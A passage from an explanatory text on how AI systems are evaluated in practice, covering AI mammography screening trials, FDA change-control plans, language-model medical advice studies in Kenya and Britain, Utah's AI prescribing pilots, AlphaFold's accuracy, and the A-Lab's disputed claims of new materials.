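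The types of cancer are somewhat reassuring. Radiologists found three low-grade in situ cancers in each group, but they found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, with AI and 6 without it. The AI group had 38 interval cancers over 20 millimetres across, and the control group had 48. The 2026 position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* presents the extra detections as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. That may well be right, but 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade 1, the least aggressive grade, and the comparisons by type involve few cases. Results from later screening rounds would be more informative than any further analysis of this one.

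### A trial in place of a proof

The MASAI trial shows that people can benefit from AI that nobody has formally verified. There is no mathematical definition of how a cancer looks on a mammogram, so nobody could state a theorem that the AI program, Transpara, finds cancers. Transpara is also a commercial product whose code the researchers could not share. They tested it by counting patient outcomes, much as a drug trial does for a pill whose mechanism is only partly understood.

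Several features of screening made this possible. A biopsy shows fairly definitely whether a patient has cancer, whereas researchers studying sepsis got different results depending on how they defined the disease. Sweden's cancer registry helps researchers trace cancers that screening missed. Screening also already used double reading, which gave the researchers a standard for comparison and let them remove one human check from most examinations while keeping another.

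That remaining check mattered a great deal because the software was often wrong. In the safety analysis, 2,875 examinations scored 10, and radiologists found cancer in 208 of them, or one in 14. Recalling every woman with that score would have alarmed more than 2,600 women in whom they found no cancer. The radiologists recalled 416, half of whom had cancer. Even in the extra-high-risk group, where their instructions favoured recall, they recalled only 39% of the women. In terms of the earlier break-even illustration, checking added no new work, since radiologists already read every mammogram and now read fewer of them twice.

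The trial therefore tested a procedure that included the network. A proof about the network would not have covered any effect of the workflow or of radiologists learning to use the scores. In two other prospective studies, from Sweden and Hungary, researchers fitted AI into the workflow differently and detection rose by only 4% to 5%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the different software or workflow may explain the smaller gain. They also note that the gain in MASAI grew from 20% at the safety check to 29% by the end, perhaps because radiologists had learned how to use the scores.

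The MASAI trial measured average results. With about 420 cancers in the AI group, it could easily have failed to reveal that the software always scores a rare kind of tumour too low. For instance, radiologists found 31 invasive lobular cancers with AI and 40 without it, but the trial was too small to tell whether this difference was due to chance. No one tested whether a deliberately altered image could fool the program either. Assurance about the worst case requires another kind of evidence, but a health service does not have to wait for it to decide whether its patients benefit overall.

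However, the method is slow and expensive. MASAI needed more than 100,000 women and took almost five years from first enrolment to main result. Few products are tested this way. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) describes prospective trials of AI medical devices as "relatively lacking" and says developers have trained most imaging models on past data alone.

### When the software changes

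The result also comes from one particular setting. Sixteen radiologists at a single centre in Malmö read all the images, which came from one model of X-ray machine. Fourteen of them had more than five years' experience, and a novice reading alone might defer to the score more often. Lång and colleagues warn that even experienced readers could come to rely on it too much once they believe it is safe. The Swedish programme also already recalled few women. Nobody recorded the participants' ethnicity, so the trial can't show whether the software works equally well across ethnic groups.

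The trial used version 1.7 of Transpara, but version 2.1 became available to clinics in December 2024, more than a year before the trial's main result appeared. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 117,709 old examinations from Norway. Among cancers that radiologists had found at screening, 93.5% received a score of 10 from version 2.1, compared with 87.1% from version 1.7. Among interval cancers, the shares were 44.5% with version 2.1 and 45% with version 1.7.

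Some individual results got worse. Eleven cancers found at screening dropped from a score of 10 to a lower one, so under the MASAI rules only one radiologist would have read those mammograms instead of two. The new version also gave a 10 to 963 of the 3,071 women whom radiologists had recalled unnecessarily, compared with 774 for the old version. The update is probably an improvement, but the researchers could not say how often radiologists would recall women when using it and concluded that its net benefit remained unknown.

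Regulators have struggled with this problem because they usually judge a device once and expect it to stay much the same. In the United States, a maker must normally apply again before changing a cleared device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. In 2022 Congress created an alternative, the *predetermined change control plan*, in which the maker describes future changes and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves them along with the device. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, explain how they will be developed and tested, and assess their benefits and risks.

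A maker that expects to retrain a mammography program on images from a new brand of X-ray machine would name that change in its plan and set the tests and passing marks beforehand. The test images should generally come from several hospitals that did not supply the training data. The maker can release the retrained program without another application only if it passes those tests. The FDA's December 2024 version of the guidance treats a failure as a deviation from the plan, and selling a device that deviates from its plan is generally illegal. A significant change that the plan does not mention probably needs a new application too.

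This resembles verification more than validation, since the maker shows that the new version meets a specification agreed earlier. Its value depends on the criteria for passing. If a plan for Transpara had required only that the new version give high scores to more of the cancers radiologists had already found, version 2.1 would have passed easily, and nobody would have learned how it affected recalls or interval cancers.

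So far few makers use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that researchers found them for only 43 of the 794 AI devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. In April 2026 the FDA recommended the plans again when it refused to exempt some radiology software from review before sale. According to *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* (Becker's Hospital Review), its reasons included variable performance and the limits of monitoring after sale.

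Monitoring can catch obvious faults. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study of 950 AI devices, of which 60 were involved in 182 product recalls, most often for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. But a maker can recall a product only after someone notices a fault, and a small loss of accuracy may be mistaken for bad luck.

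In screening, false alarms are much easier to monitor than missed cancers. A recalled woman has further tests, so a clinic soon learns whether the alarm was false, but a missed cancer may not surface for two years. A programme that screens 50,000 women a year and matches the AI group's results would recall about 1,050 women, give or take 6% by chance, so a 20% jump in recalls would stand out within the year. It would expect about 78 interval cancers, but chance alone could move that figure by more than 20% in either direction, so an increase as large as the trial's safety margin could go unnoticed in a single year's figures.

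The MASAI researchers planned to store the trial's mammograms so that they could run later versions of the AI on them and compare the scores with the known outcomes. This would quickly show whether an update gave low scores to cancers the old version caught, but only new screening data can show how radiologists would respond to the new scores. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) notes that Congress has ordered the FDA to report whether it needs new legal powers to oversee how AI devices perform after sale.

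## Language models giving medical advice

Mammography software answers one question about one kind of image. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to reply to whatever people type. Users can ask it any medical question in any wording, and they may leave out the most important symptom. Nobody can define the right answer for every such conversation, so researchers use several indirect measures of performance. A model can score very well on some of these without helping patients much.

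### Partial rules and substitute measures

Doctors can specify parts of medical advice as explicit rules. Penda Health, a chain of affordable clinics in Nairobi, built decision trees for some common conditions into its electronic records several years before it used a language model. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) reports that adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year, helped by other quality programmes. But the trees were too narrow for the variety of patients who came in. When Penda later added a language model, one clinician complained that it advised against injections even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting everything up. A rule preferring tablets would need an exception for that patient, and more exceptions for cases nobody had thought of.

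Doctors also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Pairs of physicians independently reviewed 1,387 Penda visits, and their agreement on whether the clinician had made an error was between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Anyone writing a complete specification would first have to settle those disagreements.

The cheapest way to test a model's medical advice indirectly is to give it medical licensing questions. These have agreed answers, but they include all the relevant facts. Another method is to grade conversations. Doctors write down what a good reply should contain, and a person or another model marks the replies. This suits open-ended advice better, though the result depends on the marker and on how realistic the patient's side of the conversation is.

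Testers can also ask the same question many times and keep the worst reply. A model that gives a dangerous answer 5% of the time has a 56% chance of giving at least one in 16 independent attempts, even though its average score may be excellent. Patient outcomes are the most relevant measure, but they are also the slowest to collect, and in primary care most patients recover whatever anyone advises. A general clinic also has no single outcome to count, as the MASAI researchers had with cancers.

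### Checking clinicians' decisions in Nairobi

Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised internship, provide most primary care in Kenya. Penda's tool, AI Consult, checks their work. Whenever a clinical officer finishes part of a patient's record, such as the symptoms, tests, diagnosis or drugs, the software sends the notes and local guidelines to OpenAI's model GPT-4o. A green mark means no concern, and a yellow one comes with optional advice. A red alert opens a window that the officer has to acknowledge, but she can still keep her original decision.

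From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits. The tool ran silently for the other clinicians, so researchers could see which alerts they would have received. A panel of 108 physicians read a random sample of 5,666 visit records without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. After the first month, which Penda treated as a settling-in period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

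Korom and colleagues calculate that the tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. Those figures imply that the panel found diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it. It found meaningful treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and still in about 49% with it.

OpenAI funded the study, selected the physicians on the panel and took part in the analysis and reporting. Random assignment and blinded review limit how much a sponsor can influence a result. A more serious problem is that the panel judged written records, and the tool led clinicians to write more. By the end, their typical note was 600 characters long, compared with 490 for colleagues without the tool, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. The biggest improvement, a 32% drop in errors, was in history-taking, where the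 reviewers had little evidence besides the note.

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) describe a way to reduce this problem that they used at two Nigerian clinics. On-site physicians examined and treated the same patients as the health workers, then judged the workers' plans from before and after the model's feedback without knowing which was which. Laboratory tests provided a further check.

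Penda also phoned its patients eight days after their visits, and fewer than 40% answered. Of those, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Patients' behaviour can also be a misleading measure of quality of care. Those who had received inappropriate drugs were less likely to seek care elsewhere (8%, compared with 12% of those given only appropriate drugs), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

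As with the sepsis alarms, much depended on whether staff acted on the alerts. In the first month, clinicians who saw red alerts left them unresolved almost as often as clinicians who never saw them, and treatment errors fell by only 4%, which may have been chance. Penda then made the software faster, coached its staff and told each clinician how they ranked against colleagues, while keeping GPT-4o as the underlying model. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%. Clinicians with the tool typically spent 16 minutes on each visit instead of 13, a substantial increase for a busy clinic.

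*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reported a later randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics, with 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers. None of its authors worked for OpenAI, though three worked for Penda. An expert panel judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. The clinics contributed unequally to the two groups, and after the researchers adjusted for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show that AI reduced treatment failures.

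These findings conflict less than they seem to. If clinician error caused every treatment failure and the tool prevented 13% of them, failures would fall from 20 to about 17 per 1,000 patients. The trial could not have detected such a small benefit, because its results were compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 to one more. Expert reviewers again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans as better with AI, but patients may have benefited modestly or not at all.

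Averages can also hide rare cases in which the tool helps a patient greatly. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer named Njeri who, with the tool's help, noticed a whooshing sound in an infant's chest that she says she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. One such case would barely change the average for 4,693 patients, and the benefits of the diagnosis may come long after the fourteenth day.

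### Where members of the public lost the information

Unlike the clinicians at Penda, most people who consult a chatbot at home do not know what to examine and record. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested 1,298 people in Britain to see how much this matters.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, each describing someone with symptoms at home, and agreed on the best course of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each case. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Participants had to choose a course of action and name the conditions they had considered. Each group gave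 600 responses.

When the researchers gave the models the full text of the scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs, roughly the difference between 47% and 33%.

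In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, well below the 95% they reached when given the full scenario. Researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out necessary information that a doctor would have asked for, and only seven of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes of their own, such as focusing on an irrelevant detail.

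The second loss came when many users did not use a correct answer the model had given them. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of which were right. Users had to choose among them, and their final lists were hardly more accurate (39% right).

Inconsistent replies made the choice harder. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In an average over many conversations, the second reply is one error among hundreds, but it could have been fatal for a real patient.

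Exam questions and simulated patients, the usual substitutes for testing with real users, did not predict these failures. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 licensing-exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored over 80% on a topic where its human users scored under 20%. They also replaced the participants with a language model told to play a patient without medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and their results on a given scenario did not predict how real people would do on it. One likely reason is that a model asked to play a confused patient still describes the symptoms quite well.

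People who are frightened or in pain may behave differently from the experiment's participants, who were paid £2.25 to imagine it. The participants also used models from 2024, which newer ones have far surpassed. A newer model might ask better questions and give one clear recommendation, though Bean and colleagues think it unclear whether higher scores would carry over to real users. But GPT-4o was also the model behind AI Consult, which automatically collected a trained clinician's notes and returned its advice to someone who could judge it. The contrast suggests that much of the unreliability in the experiment came from the exchange between person and model.

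### What Utah can learn from 100 acne patients

Another way to make a system dependable is to limit what it does. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which AI prescribes acne treatments to adults without a doctor's visit. Utah was the first state to allow this, according to *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (Vohnoutka, 2026). The patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face with a phone. The system then chooses from a short list of approved topical treatments. It does not treat severe acne.

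This restriction restores part of the specification. A programmer could prove that the software never prescribes a drug outside the list, just as they could prove that a spam filter obeys its address-book rule. They would still have to test whether the software correctly identifies acne and chooses a suitable cream.

Physician oversight loosens in three stages, according to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), which draws on the company's own description. In the first stage, two physicians must independently approve each prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the second, of up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. In the third, physicians review a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests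 AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) mentions only one physician in the first stage and describes the third-stage samples as weekly. The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight, so the third cannot begin before late December 2026.

If the physicians find no failures in *n* independent cases, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the *p* for which (1 − *p*) to the power *n* equals 5%, as in the earlier calculation for 3,000 cases. The bound is about 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If reviewers detect only a share *s* of failures, the bound becomes about 3/(*sn*).

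| Cases with no failure found | Upper bound if reviewers detect every failure | Upper bound if they detect half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.2% |

The rule assumes that later patients will resemble the ones already reviewed. The first people to download a new app may be younger or healthier than those who follow, and after a software update the cases already reviewed would count for less. The rule also assumes that one failure does not make another more likely, which would be wrong if the system misreads one type of skin.

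The assumption about detection is at least as doubtful. Some acne creams are unsuitable in pregnancy, but a physician who reviews a case from the same questionnaire and photographs cannot tell that a patient is pregnant if she forgot to mention it. A rash may also appear only after the review.

An audit of about 100 cases can miss unsafe advice that is rare. Penda's staff audited 100 randomly chosen cases from an early version of AI Consult and found no unsafe replies among the 99 they could assess, which gives an upper bound of about 3% on the unsafe rate. In the later trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 11 of them unsafe and inappropriate, and another 31 somewhat so. These figures are not directly comparable, because the audit covered a different version and all kinds of replies. But if a system gave unsafe advice 1.1% of the time, an audit of 99 cases would find none about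 a third of the time.

Utah's targets for moving to the next stage are 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, and the state must also approve the move in writing. If physicians disagreed with the system on five of the first 100 patients, it would meet the agreement target, but the true disagreement rate could still be about 10%. A disagreement isn't necessarily a failure by the system, since two dermatologists might also choose different creams. Nolla says clinicians have already agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations, but that figure means little unless we know how often clinicians agree with one another.

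The counts are far too small to show how often serious adverse events occur. If one patient in 10,000 had a serious reaction, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing any in 500 patients. The case for the pilot's safety therefore rests mainly on decades of experience with the drugs. That is a reasonable basis for mild acne treatments, and it is why the short list matters more than the number of reviews.

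Utah's earlier pilot, run by the company Doctronic, involves riskier drugs. Its AI renews existing prescriptions for 192 medicines, including drugs for diabetes and depression. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians will review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. If each patient renews one drug, physicians will review an average of fewer than seven cases per drug.

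In a letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that the state had not consulted it and urged an immediate suspension. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). Nolla worked with the board before launching the acne pilot.

Neither review process settles the pilots' status under federal law. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), relaxes certain state rules for twelve months and explicitly does not endorse the product. Law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state cannot waive federal requirements and that the acne pilot raises the question of whether the software is a medical device that needs FDA permission. Utah has also approved pilots for prescription refills by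 another company and for pelvic floor exercise plans, but neither had begun by early October.

### Compared with no care at all

Supporters of medical AI often object that critics compare it with a good doctor when many patients would otherwise see nobody. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, makes this argument for the acne app, and ASCO AI in Oncology reports that about one in three Americans live in a "health-care desert". The shortage is far worse in sub-Saharan Africa, which has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the rich countries of the OECD. If the alternative really is nothing, a system can make many mistakes and still be worth having, as the earlier break-even formula shows.

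Bean and colleagues' control group is the most direct test of this argument, because its members had no doctor either, and they did at least as well as the people with chatbots. Someone with an internet connection but no chatbot would usually use a search engine, so a chatbot's benefit is only what it adds to that, which in this experiment was nothing measurable. The result might differ with a newer model, or in a country without a free, reliable health website in the local language.

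Advice can also be worse than none if it persuades someone not to seek help. A person with a sudden, terrible headache might well go to hospital without advice, but could stay at home if a chatbot recommends resting in a dark room. Participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent their scenario was, so neither chatbots nor search engines corrected this mistake.

The Kenyan studies concern people who had already reached a clinic, so they cannot show what a model would do for people without access to one. Agweyu and colleagues note that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached the health system. For those patients, the relevant comparison is a clinician without AI. Compared with that, the tool has improved the recorded care but has not yet measurably improved patients' health.

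The objection is more persuasive for mild acne. The drugs are well understood, $4.99 a month costs much less than most visits to a dermatologist, and a patient who gets the wrong cream can usually stop using it. But untreated mild acne is rarely dangerous, so the benefit per patient is also small, and some users would otherwise have bought a cream at a pharmacy or eventually seen a doctor. Agreement with physicians and counts of adverse events don't measure how many users would have done so. Utah could find out by offering the app to a random half of the people on dermatologists' waiting lists and comparing the two groups' skin a few months later.

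## Protein structure prediction and an automated materials laboratory

A wrong prediction usually does less damage in a laboratory than in a clinic, because scientists can test it before anyone relies on it. The quality of the test then matters as much as that of the prediction. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, makes many mistakes, but biologists can compare its predictions with X-ray measurements, and they find it very useful. At the A-Lab, a robotic materials laboratory in California, software also judged whether each experiment had worked. Its creators later had to narrow their claim that it had made new materials.

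### How AlphaFold works

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called *residues* once they join the chain, that folds into a particular shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does, but finding it by experiment can take months or years. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that experimenters had found the shapes of about 100,000 proteins, out of billions with known sequences.

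DeepMind built AlphaFold to predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. The program first collects similar sequences from other organisms. Residues that touch in the folded protein tend to change together as species evolve, so these sequences contain clues to its shape. A neural network uses the clues to estimate where the atoms lie, then feeds the estimate back into itself several times to improve it.

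Every two years, a contest called CASP gives entrants the sequences of proteins whose shapes experimenters have worked out but not yet published, so nobody can train on the answers. In 2020, AlphaFold's median error in the position of the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms (Å), which is less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 Å). The next best entry's median error was 2.8 Å. Jumper and colleagues also tested AlphaFold on 3,144 newly published chains that had no close relatives in its training data. The median error was somewhat larger, at 1.46 Å, partly because they scored whole chains and not just compact sections.

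AlphaFold also gives each residue a confidence score from 0 to 100, known as pLDDT. The score is itself a prediction. During training, part of the network learns to estimate how closely the distances between neighbouring atoms will match those in the experimental structure. A confidence score is *calibrated* if it is right on average, as a weather forecaster is if it rains on about 70% of the days she gives a 70% chance of rain. Across 10,795 protein chains, Jumper and colleagues found that

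measured accuracy ≈ 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17.

A chain with an average score of 90 had a measured accuracy of about 89, and one with a score of 50 had an accuracy of about 49. The correlation between score and accuracy was 0.76, so an individual protein's accuracy could still differ a good deal from its score. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* also reports good calibration for single residues, and argues that predictions must be well calibrated to be useful in practice.

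The scores matter most for *disordered* proteins, or disordered parts of proteins, which have no fixed shape. AlphaFold still outputs coordinates for them, which a naive user might take literally, but it usually gives them low scores. In human proteins, only 36% of residues score above 90, and 42% score below 70. Many of the low scores are probably correct, because the residues belong to regions with no single shape to predict.

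### Confident predictions that experiments contradict

Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, compared AlphaFold's predictions with maps of where the electrons lie in protein crystals. They took 215 structures that other scientists had published over six months, recomputed the maps without the published models, and used the 102 best maps for most of their analysis. They computed the maps with help from AlphaFold predictions, so any resulting bias should have favoured AlphaFold. The published models still fitted the maps much better, with an average correlation of 0.86 compared with 0.56 for the predictions.

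They also measured how far each residue's central carbon atom was from its position in the published model:

| Confidence score | Median error | Share wrong by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Same protein in two different crystals | 0.3 Å | 5% |

The last row provides a baseline, because a protein's shape varies a little with its surroundings. Even AlphaFold's most confident predictions had about twice the error that this variation would explain. Some of the error came from distortion over long distances. The confidence score applies to each residue's neighbourhood, so every part of a protein can score well even if two parts are at the wrong angle to each other.

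Side chains, the parts of residues that stick out from the backbone, often do a protein's chemical work. Among residues scoring at least 70, about 7% of the predicted side chains clearly contradicted the X-ray data. Terwilliger and colleagues also checked 733 residues that the original scientists had mentioned by name in their publications and again found 7% wrong, so errors were as common in the parts biologists cared about as elsewhere.

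These errors are hard to spot from the prediction alone. AlphaFold's structures scored slightly better than the experimental ones on the usual measures of chemical plausibility, with 0.2% of side chains in unusual positions compared with 1.5%, so a reviewer who checked only plausibility might well have preferred the wrong structure.

How much an error in a predicted structure matters depends on how the prediction is used. Terwilliger and colleagues note that an error of 1.1 Å may hardly affect a comparison of distantly related proteins, whose shapes can differ by 2 or 3 Å anyway. The same error could mislead a chemist who wants to know how a drug fits into a protein. AlphaFold, as they tested it, also left out drugs, metal ions and other molecules that bind to proteins, and had only a limited ability to handle proteins that switch between several shapes.

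AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, can model proteins together with other molecules, including DNA and many small compounds. It gives a confidence score for each atom, which biologists now report with their models, as in *Characterization of the Mos10 (Vps60) ESCRT-III complex*. The error rates in the table come from the earlier version and may not apply to AlphaFold 3. Although AlphaFold 3 covers more binding partners, a conclusion that depends on the exact position of a few atoms still needs an experiment.

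### Using a wrong prediction to get the right structure

AlphaFold has clearly helped crystallographers, the experimenters who might have seemed most likely to lose their jobs to it. When X-rays pass through a protein crystal, a detector records the brightness of the scattered waves but not their *phase*, which is how the waves' peaks line up. Crystallographers need the phases to compute a map of the atoms. They often borrow approximate phases from a known protein structure with a similar shape, but sometimes no known structure is close enough.

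In crystallography, an AlphaFold prediction can replace a starting model based on a known structure. The prediction only has to be roughly right, because the experimental data then show where to correct it. *AlphaFold two years on* describes cases in which predictions worked after every starting model based on known structures had failed. *An outlook on structural biology after AlphaFold* reports that the main crystallography programs have added support for this approach. *Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction* describes software that alternates between predicting a structure and rebuilding it to fit the data.

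This is good evidence that AlphaFold speeds up one step of research. It is weaker evidence about biology as a whole, since we can't tell from individual successes how many structures scientists would have solved anyway, or how many led to a treatment. AlphaFold misplaces a tenth of the residues it predicts with most confidence, but it still saves crystallographers a lot of work because they can correct its errors using measurements. The strict reading, on which an unreliable system brings no benefit, is therefore wrong in this case.

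### The A-Lab's claim

Materials scientists have a similar surplus of predictions. The Materials Project, a public database, lists crystals that chemists have made and many others that exist only as calculations. Calculations predict that a compound is stable if no mixture of other compounds with the same elements would have lower energy, but somebody then has to try to make it.

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes the A-Lab, which makes inorganic materials with little human help. Researchers gave it a list of compounds that a database marked as theoretical and as stable or very nearly stable. For each compound, a program trained on published recipes suggested up to five sets of ingredients, and another program chose a temperature. Robot arms mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground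 up the result and put it in an X-ray machine.

X-rays reflect from a crystal at angles that depend on how its atoms are arranged, which produces a pattern of peaks. One program identified the compounds from this pattern. A second program checked the result by *Rietveld refinement*, which calculates the pattern a proposed crystal would produce and adjusts the details until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. If the target made up less than half of the sample, the laboratory designed another recipe and tried again.

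The laboratory ran 353 experiments in 17 days. The researchers reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds, which they called new. The paper's first title was *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*.

### Why the automated check passed so much

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, went through the X-ray data and concluded that none of the materials was new. They counted 43 claimed compounds, because the A-Lab's researchers had made two more with human help, and looked most closely at the 36 that each reportedly made up more than half of its sample. They found at least one serious problem with 35 of these. In 18 cases, the calculated pattern matched the measured one too poorly to prove anything. In 24, the sample was probably a known compound in which two elements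 were mixed at random.

This mixing is called *compositional disorder*. In an ordered crystal, each element has its own positions, whereas in a disordered one different elements share some of the positions at random. Disorder is common in real crystals but difficult to calculate, so the Materials Project contains only ordered ones. Its list of "theoretical" compounds therefore includes many ordered versions of materials that chemists already know in disordered form.

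One example is Mg₃NiO₄, which the researchers obtained by regrinding and reheating a sample by hand. The predicted crystal, with magnesium and nickel in separate positions, should produce an extra peak at about 21 degrees, but the measured pattern has no such peak. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide also mix in any proportion, and the spacing of the atoms in the mixture lies between those of the pure oxides, 4.214 Å and 4.172 Å. With three parts magnesium to one part nickel, it should be

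0.75 × 4.214 + 0.25 × 4.172 ≈ 4.203 Å.

The A-Lab's researchers found a unit-cell length of 4.203 Å for one sample, which was almost certainly an ordinary mixture that chemists had studied for years. Five other compounds were related to Naples yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used. In three of them, the mixed elements scatter X-rays so similarly that the measurement could hardly have shown whether their atoms were arranged in an ordered pattern.

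The database left out disorder, and the A-Lab's software took its reference pattern from the same database, so neither the prediction nor the automatic check accounted for disorder. Where the automatic fit was poor and the researchers suspected disorder, they tried a disordered version of the target, and if that fitted they still counted a success. Leeman and colleagues argue that a chemist has to ask not only whether a new compound could explain the data, but also whether any known compound, or a mixture of several, could explain them equally well.

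The A-Lab's software also had a confidence score. It ran 100 variants of one neural network, each with half of its connections switched off at random, and counted how many identified the same compound. But all the variants were trained on the same set of candidate crystals, so if the right answer was missing from that set, they could agree and still be wrong. AlphaFold's developers, by contrast, had compared its scores with structures that experimenters determined separately.

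Gerbrand Ceder, one of the laboratory's leaders, replied in December 2023. According to Chemistry World (2024), he gave further data supporting the results and accepted that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim was to find out what an autonomous laboratory could do. Robert Palgrave, one of the critics, called the automated analysis "completely novice human level".

The researchers eventually published an *Author Correction*. They wrote that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They reanalysed the patterns by hand, and reviewers examined this work. The reanalysis confirmed 36 successes out of 57 targets and left four inconclusive. The paper now states that a partly disordered version of a target counts as a success.

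By that definition the A-Lab did fairly well, and a laboratory that can make most of the compounds on a list in 17 days is useful. But the correction drops the claim that attracted the most attention. At least two review articles, *Artificial Intelligence Empowered New Materials* and *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, repeat the original figure of 41 new compounds.

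### When the test contains the answers

The correction also removed a compound that had been in the A-Lab's training data by mistake. This is a small case of *data leakage*, in which a model gets information during training or testing that it would not have in real use. Leakage usually makes the model look better than it is.

The simplest kind of leakage involves duplicates. Suppose a model gets 60% of new cases right, but 30% of its test cases are copies of ones it has memorised. Its test score will be 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 60%, or 72%. Another kind involves information that reveals the answer. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) describes a model that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients were taking drugs for it. The first Epic sepsis model had a similar problem because it used antibiotics as a predictor.

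Kapoor and Narayanan's main example is civil war prediction, where several political scientists had reported that complex machine-learning models far outperformed logistic regression, a much older method. The two researchers found 12 papers with complete data and code, and reran the analysis wherever they found an error. Four papers had leakage, and they were the only four that claimed the complex models were better.

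In one of the four papers, researchers had estimated missing values from all their data, including the cases they had set aside for testing. The training data therefore contained traces of the test data, which complex models are especially good at picking up. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models' advantage disappeared in three of the papers. In the fourth, the complex model's lead in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01.

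They collected reports of leakage from 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. These numbers cannot be used to estimate the share of all such research that is faulty, because nobody drew a random sample. The counts are probably too low, since most of the reviews did not examine the papers' code. A paper with leakage may still have reached a correct conclusion.

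CASP prevents the most direct forms of leakage by keeping the answers secret until everyone has submitted their predictions. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend that other fields use similar arrangements where possible, with an independent organiser holding the test data. Few scientists have a steady supply of unpublished answers like the one protein crystallographers provide.

### Predicted materials since the A-Lab

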